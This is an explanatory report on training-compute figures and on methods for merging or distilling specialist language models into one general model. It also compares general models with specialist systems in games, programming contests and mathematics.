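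Anthropic appears to have reached the frontier with much smaller training runs. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. These include some models that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than 9 × 10^26 FLOPs.

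backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, that the figure includes post-training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more. The figure for Astra is also an outside estimate, and Anthropic says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledges that the company can't see their data. Concentrating on fewer kinds of task could also reduce the compute a company needs, but Kaplan's figure doesn't distinguish that effect from the effect of better algorithms. Like the figure for GPT-5,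 it also excludes the compute used in the experiments that produced those algorithms.

### Whether emphasis shows in results

Kaplan's post includes some evidence that emphasis on a stage of training affects results. These figures for OpenAI's models come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. AECI is a capability index on which higher scores are better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
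|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, with much more pretraining, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher, presumably because of reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show a similar but smaller effect, with scores rising from 130 to 133 and then 140 despite nearly identical losses.

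A single index can't show whether those gains were broad. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks because they are easy to mark. A model could therefore raise its index score mainly by improving at mathematics and code. GPT-4.5 might still be the better model for something the index measures poorly, such as writing style.

Results in separate subjects are more informative, and they don't always match a company's priorities. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering, although OpenAI had spent months concentrating on Codex. Anthropic had concentrated on software for longer, and OpenAI had started out behind in realistic programming work. Mathematics also has fewer of the complications that Brockman described, such as messy codebases and users who interrupt.

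Brockman calls current models "jagged" because they are superhuman at many tasks, including much programming, but still struggle with some basic things that any person can do. Some of this unevenness comes from training choices, and some from the difficulty of collecting data or checking answers in a subject. Rankings of finished models can't separate these causes, because the models also differ in size, algorithms and total compute. A fairer test would be to train two copies of one model with equal compute but different shares of programming tasks, then compare them in every subject. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can afford to run that experiment at full scale, but they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

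## Combining separately trained specialists into one general model

OpenAI sold separate programming models for a time and then built their abilities into GPT-5.4. Several other developers, most of them Chinese, now plan from the start to combine specialists. They copy one model, train each copy on a different kind of task, and then train a single model to do what all the copies can do. Customers usually get only the combined model.

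### Why train specialists only to merge them

Joint reinforcement learning, which mixes mathematics problems, programming tasks and chat prompts in one run, is the obvious way to teach one model several skills, but it is awkward because the skills need different kinds of training. A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but a software task may take the model dozens of steps in a sandbox (an isolated computer where it can run code). Updates for different skills can also interfere with each other. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 31-billion-parameter model whose developers found it hard to get good results in every domain from joint training, so they trained specialists and combined them.

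A developer can instead train one model on each skill in turn, but the result depends on the order. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model first on following instructions, then on mathematics, then on software engineering. The final model achieved 98 per cent of a specialist's improvement in following instructions but only 57 per cent in mathematics, where its performance fell during the software stage.

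Teams training separate specialists can work in parallel and choose their own settings, and a failed run affects only one specialist. For a large company, this convenience may matter as much as avoiding interference between subjects. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning updates for different subjects were almost at right angles to each other, so joint training may do only modest harm. In the Xiaomi experiment, joint training kept 88 per cent of the specialists' improvements.

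The idea predates the current pipelines. Branch-Train-Merge, a method from 2022, trained copies of a language model on different collections of text, then averaged their parameters or combined their predictions. In September 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek combined its chat and coding models into one, DeepSeek-V2.5. By 2026 the approach had become common in post-training. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists five model families that use a version of it: MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2. It has also been used for very small models. According to *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), an Alibaba team used four specialists to train a 300-million-parameter model for phones.

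### How DeepSeek trained V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the method at a much larger scale. The bigger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it activates 49 billion for each token. After pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens, DeepSeek took these steps:

1. It made a separate expert for each domain, including mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions.
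2. It fine-tuned each expert on good examples from that domain.
3. It trained each expert further by reinforcement learning, with rewards designed for the domain.
4. It trained a single student model to match the experts.

DeepSeek used more than ten specialists as teachers for the final V4 model. V4 can answer at once, reason at length, or reason for as long as is useful, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for these modes with different penalties for long answers. Specialists in this kind of pipeline can therefore differ in how they respond as well as in subject.

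DeepSeek completely replaced the joint reinforcement learning stage used for its previous model, V3.2, with a stage in which V4 learned from the experts. DeepSeek says this avoids the performance losses that joint training and weight merging often cause. But it still had to decide how much each skill matters, because V4's training objective gives every expert a weight.

### Merging the weights

The cheapest way to combine specialists is to do arithmetic on their parameters. If all the specialists started as copies of one model, the merged model is

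θ_merged = θ_0 + α_1(θ_1 − θ_0) + … + α_K(θ_K − θ_0)

- θ_0 is the list of parameters in the shared starting model.
- θ_k is the list of parameters in specialist k, and K is the number of specialists.
- θ_k − θ_0 is the specialist's task vector, which records how its training changed each parameter.
- α_k sets how much of that change to keep.

Setting every α to 1/K gives the plain average of the specialists. Setting every α to 1 adds all the changes in full.

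Suppose a model has two parameters, both equal to 1. Training on mathematics changes them to (1.4, 1.0), and training on code changes them to (0.8, 1.2). The changes, called task vectors, are (0.4, 0) and (−0.2, 0.2). Averaging the specialists gives (1.1, 1.1), which keeps only a quarter of the change that mathematics training made to the first parameter. Adding both task vectors to the original model gives (1.2, 1.2), which keeps half of it. A refinement called TIES drops the smaller changes and, where specialists change a parameter in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in one direction.

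Results depend heavily on the merging method. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, averaging three specialists kept 33 per cent of their improvements, while another way of adding up the task vectors kept 86 per cent.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding task vectors applies every specialist's changes to every input, so changes that were useful for code also alter how the model processes a geometry problem. This does harm because code and geometry use some of the same directions inside the network.

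Their alternative looks at those inputs. Each specialist answers a few hundred problems from its own domain and then reads its answers back, while a program records what every layer receives. For each layer, they then calculate the weights W that come closest to reproducing all the specialists' outputs:

minimise the sum over specialists d of the average of ‖Wx − W_d·x‖²

where x is an input that the layer receives in specialist d, and W_d is that specialist's version of the layer. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no training.

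They tested the method on a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both made from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The merged model averaged 61.1 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for the mathematics specialist and 53.6 for the coding specialist. This comparison favours the merged model, because each specialist is weak outside its own field. Choosing the right specialist for each benchmark would give an average of 62.8. The starting model averaged about 31.5, so the merged model kept roughly 94 per cent of the improvement possible with the right specialist each time.

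Some of the mathematics specialist's answers repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. These answers were few but so long that they distorted the calculation. Without removing them, the method did no better than adding task vectors on the hardest problems, which came from AIME25, a competition mathematics test.

### Learning from several teachers

DeepSeek and Xiaomi used multi-teacher on-policy distillation instead, in which the student practises and the specialists correct it. Each round goes as follows:

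1. The training program picks a prompt, such as a calculus problem, and notes which specialist covers it.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. The specialist reads the student's answer and, at each position, gives the probability it would have assigned to every possible next token.
4. The program compares those probabilities with the student's own.
5. It adjusts the student's parameters to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.

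The usual measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At one position in the answer it is

KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the specialist's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the student has written "the derivative of x² is" and only three tokens could come next:

| Next token | Student, p | Specialist, q | ln(q/p) |
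|---|---|---|---|
| "2x" | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| "x" | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ −0.235 + 0.555 + 0 = 0.32

If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.05. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the specialist's exactly.

The last column of the table gives each token's score. If the student generated "x", the score would be −1.39, and training would make "x" less likely. Many developers use only the score of the token the student generated, which takes little compute but is noisy. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so it made the comparison over all of the more than 100,000 possible tokens.

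The divergence is "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability. The penalty is therefore largest for tokens that the student is likely to write and the specialist is not. The forward version weights tokens by the specialist's probability, which pushes the student to cover everything the specialist might write.

This gives the student much more information than reinforcement learning, which typically gives a single reward for a whole answer. If a 2,000-token solution fails, the student gets 2,000 corrections and can learn where it went wrong. In the Xiaomi experiment, the distilled student roughly matched the specialists after about 25,000 practice samples in following instructions and 30,000 in software engineering. Joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 samples in each domain to come close.

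The student also practises on its own mistakes. A developer could instead fine-tune it on the specialists' finished solutions, but a good mathematician's solutions rarely show how to recover from a beginner's error. Ma and colleagues compared all these methods, using the same starting model and the same three domains:

| Method | Share of the specialists' improvement kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Averaging weights | 33 |
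| Reinforcement learning on one skill after another | 78 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 82 |
| Adding task vectors | 86 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 88 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 94 |

The lead over joint training is small. The mathematics specialist improved by only about 9 points, so a one-point error in the student's mathematics score would change the overall figure by almost 4 percentage points.

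They also applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters. The combined model matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. It fell 2.2 points short on a test of following instructions and 0.8 points short on a test of fixing real software.

### When the specialists have moved far apart

Combining specialists is easier when they still resemble the model they came from. Reinforcement learning on a single domain tends to change a model only slightly, and most published experiments use specialists trained this way. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder case at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. They trained six specialists from a 35-billion-parameter model, each with large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The six specialized in following instructions, perceiving images and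 video, carrying out business tasks as an agent, understanding business material, general reasoning, and reasoning within the company's own domain.

How far each specialist had moved was measured by comparing its 32 most likely next tokens with the student's. The lists shared 86 per cent of their tokens for perception but only 69 per cent for general reasoning. When the lists differ that much, the specialist's corrections concern tokens to which the student assigns very low probability, so the student has difficulty learning from them.

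Ordinary multi-teacher distillation did badly here and left the student worse at agent tasks than before. Liang and colleagues identified four causes and found a remedy for each. The last column shows how much the result suffers without the remedy, in percentage points of the improvement kept:

| Cause of failure | Remedy | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| The student starts too far from its teachers | Start from the average of the student's and all six specialists' weights | 19.9 |
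| Many practice questions teach little | Use questions that the specialist gets right and the student gets wrong | 13.9 |
| Specialists with long answers dominate | Give every specialist equal weight, however long its answers are | 30.6 |
| The student drifts and loses what it knew | Add a frozen copy of the averaged starting model as another teacher | 30.5 |

Averaging the weights raised the overlap with every specialist by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, so weight merging is useful here as a first step, even though the merged model is poor on its own.

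Loss and overlap with the specialists can easily mislead a developer who is choosing questions for the student. With random questions, the student's loss was lower and its overlap was higher, but it learned less, probably because it already agreed with the specialist on most of them. Liang and colleagues also had the student retry questions it had failed, which added 6 percentage points.

The weighting problem comes from averaging the loss over all tokens. The student's answers averaged 5,500 tokens in general reasoning and 1,100 in perception, so the average reasoning question counted five times as much as the average perception question. The extra weight didn't help the skills that received it, and agent tasks, which had the largest share of the training signal, were the skill that got worse.

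After this first stage, the student's general reasoning still lagged behind the reasoning specialist's. Liang and colleagues averaged the two models' weights and ran ten more updates. This raised general reasoning from 96.9 to 99.6 per cent of the specialist's score but lowered business understanding and domain reasoning by about one point each.

### Measuring how much survives

The recovery rate is the share of the specialists' average improvement that the combined model keeps:

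recovery rate = (combined model − original student) / (specialists − original student)

Each term is an average score over all six skills, and the specialists' average counts each one only in its own domain. Before the comparison at Kuaishou, the strongest published method was IM-MOPD, from *No Pain, More Gain* (2026). It also starts from merged weights, and it adjusts each specialist's contribution during training. With an average of 72.95, compared with 70.10 for the original student and 73.67 for the specialists, its recovery rate is

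(72.95 − 70.10)/(73.67 − 70.10) = 2.85/3.57 ≈ 79.8%

The other methods compare as follows:

| Model | Average score | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 70.10 | 0 |
| Ordinary multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0 |
| TIES, the best weight merging | 71.61 | 42.3 |
| IM-MOPD | 72.95 | 79.8 |
| Four remedies only | 73.36 | 91.3 |
| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0 |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100 |

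These percentages make small differences look large. The specialists had improved on the student by only 3.57 points, so the 17-point lead in recovery over IM-MOPD is a lead of 0.62 points in the average score. The average also hides most of the combined model's losses on other skills, because it beat the perception specialist by 1.3 points. Without perception, its recovery rate is 90 per cent. Scores for four of the six skills come entirely from private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

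A second experiment used only public models and tests. It started from a model with 4 billion parameters and used five specialists, one each in medicine, law, finance, tool use and following instructions. The specialists had improved by 27 points on average, so the recovery rates are more stable than in the first experiment. The recovery rate was 97.5 per cent for the full recipe, 94.1 per cent for IM-MOPD and 71.0 per cent for ordinary distillation. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the full recipe lost most of its lead over IM-MOPD.

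How well a method works also depends on the specialists. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined five specialists that the online retailer JD.com had trained from a 30-billion-parameter model for text and images. An equally weighted merge scored 67.6, compared with 58.1 for the starting model and 70.9 for the best specialist in each domain. It therefore recovered 74 per cent of the specialists' gain over the starting model, whereas averaging weights at Kuaishou recovered only 24 per cent. Fifty updates of simple distillation then raised the merged JD.com model's score to 69.8.

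One likely reason for the difference is that two of JD.com's specialists had trained on several domains before they specialised. The document-reading specialist averaged 68.4 across all five domains, more than the merged model. Developers can therefore make merging easier by keeping their specialists fairly general, though they presumably give up some of the benefit of specialising.

### Whether the student can beat its teachers

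Ordinary distillation does not reward the student model for outperforming its teachers, because it minimizes the divergence between the student's outputs and theirs, which is lowest when the student copies them exactly. The combined model may still score slightly higher than its teachers on some tests, by chance or because training in one domain improves performance in another.

In *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026) combined two specialists that plan a robot's actions, one for tabletop tasks and one for kitchens, into one student model. All three models had 9 billion parameters each. In simulation, the student completed 58.9 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 56.9 per cent for the specialists, each in its own setting. The kitchen test had only 250 attempts, so chance could explain a two-point lead. The student's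 13-point lead over joint reinforcement learning on a set of long tabletop tasks is less likely to be due to chance.

Developers can also change the target so that the student aims past its teachers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, worked out how reinforcement learning had changed a specialist's probabilities and told the student to make a change 25 per cent larger. Suppose the starting model gives a token a probability of 0.4, the specialist gives it 0.8, and there is only one alternative. The student's new target is

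0.8 × (0.8/0.4)^0.25 ≈ 0.95 for the token

0.2 × (0.2/0.6)^0.25 ≈ 0.15 for the alternative

which, after scaling the two to add up to 1, gives the token a probability of 0.86.

One way to combine specialists is to train a student to exaggerate the changes that reinforcement learning made to them, on the assumption that a little more of what they learned would be better. In one test, a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, each with 4 billion parameters, were combined into a student of the same size. The student averaged 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in coding, compared with 46.0 and 61.2 for the specialists and 46.4 and 60.6 for ordinary distillation. Making the changes 50 per cent larger could make training unstable, so the method offers only a small improvement over the specialists.

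*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement from using the specialists only as guides. The student model learns by reinforcement learning, with a program that checks its answers. The method enlarges the part of each update that lies along the direction in which training had moved the specialist's predictions. If an update is (3, 1) and the specialist had moved in the direction (1, 0), increasing the matching part by half gives (4.5, 1). The method also strengthens updates that point in the opposite direction, so the student can move away from the specialist's predictions when the checker's results contradict them.

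Park and colleagues trained specialists in four kinds of puzzle and combined them into one student:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Four specialists, each on its own puzzle | 44.65 |
| Ordinary multi-teacher distillation | 43.10 |
| Joint reinforcement learning without teachers | 47.68 |
| Reverse distillation | 58.77 |

The combined model beat the specialists by 14.12 points and scored higher on all four puzzles. But this student model had 8 billion parameters and the specialists only 4 billion, and joint reinforcement learning without teachers also beat the specialists, by 3 points. The scores for the trained students are averages over five checkpoints, so they reflect how quickly the students learned as well as their final performance.

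This is strong evidence that small specialists can speed up the training of a larger model. A developer could work out its rewards and training tasks on small models, which take less compute, then use the results to guide the training of a large one. The finding is weaker evidence that combining specialists creates new ability, because the checker supplied the information about which answers were right. The method also can't help when a student fails every attempt at a problem, because there is no update to enlarge.

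### What the pipeline costs

By the earlier approximations, generating an answer takes about 2N operations per token and training on it takes 6N, so reinforcement learning needs at least 8N. Distillation adds 2N for a specialist of the same size to process the answer, bringing the total to 10N, or 25 per cent more. Adding more specialists doesn't change this total, because only one of them processes each answer. Ma and colleagues found that the specialists added almost no time, since they can process finished answers while the student is still generating others.

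Distillation also needs far fewer samples. If training the specialists takes as many samples per domain as joint reinforcement learning, then distilling them adds roughly a fifth to the compute, based on the Xiaomi figures. In return, the developer gets a slightly better model and can train each skill separately.

The final stage can be cheap even for a fairly large model. At Kuaishou, the main stage took 550 GPU-hours and the refinement took 35, which would cost less than $1,800 at $3 an hour for a rented chip. That excludes the large-scale training of the six specialists and the experiments that led to the recipe. Chang and colleagues used more than 60,000 GPU-hours on over 150 experiments to arrive at their simple recipe.

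Memory is a bigger problem for the largest models. Ten specialists with 1.6 trillion parameters each would take up 16 terabytes at one byte per parameter. DeepSeek keeps its specialists in central storage, loads them as needed, and sorts the training samples by specialist to reduce swapping. It also saves each specialist's last internal state instead of 100,000 probabilities per token, and recalculates the probabilities later.

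The developer can discard the specialists when training ends. Users then run one model of ordinary size, whereas the split models that Seto and colleagues trained also require a router and storage for the other copies.

### Abilities that no specialist had

A recovery rate covers only the skills for which the developer trained a specialist. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen specialists on three sets of mathematics problems, combined the specialists in different ways, and tested the resulting students on easier and harder mathematics problems outside those sets.

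The combined models scored close to their specialist teachers on the easier tests, but on competition problems they scored 11.2 points lower on average than the model they had started from. Joint reinforcement learning caused a larger drop of 15.7 points. The specialists had also become worse at competition problems, so the combined models probably inherited some of the loss.

Even with a better teacher, a 32-billion-parameter model that was good at competition problems, training on the same narrow sets of questions left the student 3 points below its starting level on the harder tests. With the same teacher, a mixture of 90 per cent school word problems and 10 per cent more varied mathematics improved the student's scores on all five tests. Some of the damage therefore comes from the choice of practice questions, which a developer can change.

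Wang and colleagues also tested whether a student could use two skills together. They taught one student to write code and to answer questions about long documents, and it improved at both. On questions about large collections of code, which need both skills, it scored 44 per cent, the same as before training, while its two teachers scored 50 and 58 per cent. That test has only 50 questions, but students in two similar experiments also scored well below their best teachers. In one, a student that learned coding and tool use improved from 6.6 to 8.1 per cent at fixing real software, while its teacher scored 9.8 per cent.

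These teachers were general models from outside the student's training pipeline, and they could already do the combined tasks to some extent. If the teachers were narrow specialists, there might be none that could do the combined tasks, and the student would then have no model to copy. The experiments also used far less varied data than a company such as DeepSeek would, and mostly one size of student, so the gap may be smaller in commercial models.

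Skills that no specialist covers can also decay unnoticed. Liang and colleagues use their frozen teacher to guard against this. They report that NVIDIA similarly used an earlier version of Nemotron 3 Ultra as the teacher in areas no specialist covered. This method can preserve old abilities but not add new ones.

To learn an ability that its teachers lack, the student needs another source of information about which answers are right. Wang and colleagues trained tiny models separately on two arithmetic operations and then tested them on problems that combined the two. The distilled models learned quickly but levelled off at 80 to 90 per cent. Models trained with joint reinforcement learning, after a short period of supervised fine-tuning, learned more slowly at first but eventually overtook them. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, including one that neither teacher would have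 given.

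## General models compared with specialist systems, field by field

The combined models in these pipelines are compared with specialists that began as copies of the same starting model. Systems built for a single field from the outset, such as chess engines and theorem provers, are usually harder for a general model to match. Comparisons with them are rarely fair, though, because the general model is often newer and trained with far more compute, and its developer may have given it extra training or specialist tools for the field.

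### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo and its successors choose moves in roughly the same way:

1. A neural network takes in the position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program tries those moves and the likely replies, and applies the network to each new position.
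3. The system plays the move that the search explored most.

From AlphaGo Zero onwards, the systems learned entirely by playing against themselves. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the final result, so the next search started with better suggestions. With each new version, DeepMind also removed some of the knowledge it had built in:

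| System | What DeepMind removed | What it still supplied | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | – | The rules, hand-designed inputs and about 30 million positions from human games | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and most hand-designed inputs | The rules and the symmetries of the Go board | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The symmetries | The rules | Go, chess and shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, during the search | The legal moves in the current position, and the result | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games |

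MuZero learns its own model of how a game works. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a network that converts a board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers, and predicts how each possible move would change it. The search then uses those predictions. MuZero remained superhuman at the board games and set new records on Atari, where earlier systems of this kind had struggled because they lacked the rules in a usable form.

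AlphaZero's method was general, but each trained copy played only one game. The chess copy took about four hours to overtake Stockfish, a leading chess engine, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games. None of those roughly 20,000 chip-hours helped at Go, because the Go copy started from random parameters.

### One model for many games

In 2022, DeepMind tried to build a general model with Gato, a single network with about 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*). It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into tokens and predicted the next token, much as a language model does.

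Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks, so it was broad but often mediocre. It also depended on specialists, because it learned to act mostly by imitating recordings of agents that other researchers had trained for one task each. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on AI agents in physical or simulated spaces, judged that Gato did not yet benefit fully from sharing one network across tasks.

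General models have since become much better at unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5, the next-best model in the comparison. Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. MuZero would have needed a new training run for each game.

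ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player can work out simple rules, whereas chess and Go depend on looking many moves ahead under known rules. Engines such as Stockfish are probably still well ahead of any general language model that plays without an engine's help. They examine millions of positions a second, while a language model would have to write out its analysis token by token.

### Programming contests

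*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialist and a general model more directly. The specialist, o1-ioi, was a version of the general reasoning model o1 that OpenAI prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI later tested o3, o1's general successor, on the same problems.

To make o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit:

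1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the contest scores separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs per subtask, and group together programs that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups, using a learned score and the programs' results on the tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtask.

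OpenAI measured the effect of each addition in simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile of human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8 |

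Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating, and about three-quarters of that gain came from choosing better among finished programs. The next general model scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1 without using any procedure designed for contests.

The olympiad results show the same order. The gold medal threshold was about 360 points out of 600.

| System | Submissions per problem | Score |
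|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

The jump from 213 to 362 points shows that o1-ioi had often written a good program but failed to pick it. With o3, OpenAI generated only 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most compute. This simple rule was enough partly because o3 had learned to check its own work. For difficult problems, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared their outputs.

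The comparison favours o3 in several ways. It had much more training compute than o1 and more recent data, although that data ended before the contest. OpenAI also tested o3 after the contest, while o1-ioi competed live. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of o3's reinforcement learning involved programming. The next general model, o3, soon overtook the specialist o1-ioi, but these results can't show whether specialising o3 would have helped as much as specialising o1.

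A procedure designed for contests can still help a weaker general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar process of generating, grouping and ranking programs with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. With this process, the model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics.

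### The mathematical olympiads of 2024 and 2025

Google DeepMind entered specialist systems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and a general model in 2025. The 2024 systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems (Google DeepMind, 2024) and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. AlphaProof treats proof as a game played in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A position is a statement that still needs proof, a move is a step in the proof, and AlphaProof wins when nothing remains to prove. Lean rejects invalid steps, so AlphaProof can practise on millions of problems without a person marking its work.

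AlphaGeometry 2 is narrower still. A language model suggests additions to a diagram, such as an extra line or circle, and a separate program applies the rules of geometry to work out what follows. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system solved 84 per cent of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Its special geometry language could express only 88 per cent of them, so it solved about 95 per cent of the problems it could attempt. Most of the problems it failed to solve were ones the language couldn't express, and engineers would have to extend the language by hand to include them.

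Google DeepMind (2025) reports that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general language model that reasons at length, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. An experimental OpenAI language model also scored 35, although OpenAI arranged its own marking.

| | 2024 specialists | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
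|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) |
| Form of the problems | Experts translated them into formal languages | Ordinary language |
| Time | Two to three days of computation | Within the contest's 4.5-hour sessions |
| External tools | Lean and a geometry engine | None |

The times come from IT-Online, and The Decoder reports that Deep Think worked without external tools. However, Google did prepare it for olympiad problems with a collection of high-quality solutions and general tips, according to TechBriefly (2025). The problems also differed between the two years, so the seven-point difference is a poor measure of progress. The lack of translation is stronger evidence for the general model, because people had to translate the problems before AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 could start.

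Companies kept developing specialist provers after 2025. According to Lean's website, AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems during the Putnam, a contest for university students.

### Research mathematics

Olympiad problems need cleverness but little advanced knowledge. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, tests more of that knowledge. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems in Tier 4, its hardest section. Each spent a few weeks on a question in their own field and turned the result into a problem whose answer a program can check.

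When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem unsolved by AI, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7 since the launch, so the two scores are for slightly different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 83 per cent on the corrected version.

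A correct final answer is easier to produce than a complete proof. First Proof (2026), a non-profit, tests whether AI systems can prove results from current research, and had 30 experts grade the proofs. In October 2026 it gave each system 24 hours and ten problems with known but unpublished solutions:

| System | Correct | Cost of the test | Adequate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 | 4 of 10 |
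| ProofCouncil, a harness using Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 | 7 of 10 |
| A system using the open model Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 | – |

ProofCouncil, a harness built by an academic team, shows what specialisation can add without changing the model. It splits up the work, checks it and calls Astra many times. It solved two more problems than Astra alone but cost 52 times as much, or more than $900 for each extra problem. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's time, but Kimi K3's result shows that a big budget doesn't make up for a weaker model.

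Problems that nobody has solved remain much harder. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, with $300 of compute for each problem. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. These results are a better guide to typical performance than a list of famous successes because they include every failure.

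### The Riemann hypothesis and Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He said he discovered it "working with Claude", according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude had attempted the same problem in August and failed. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a particular function, and the August attempt raised the proportion known to satisfy it from at least 41.6 to at least 67.2 per cent. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

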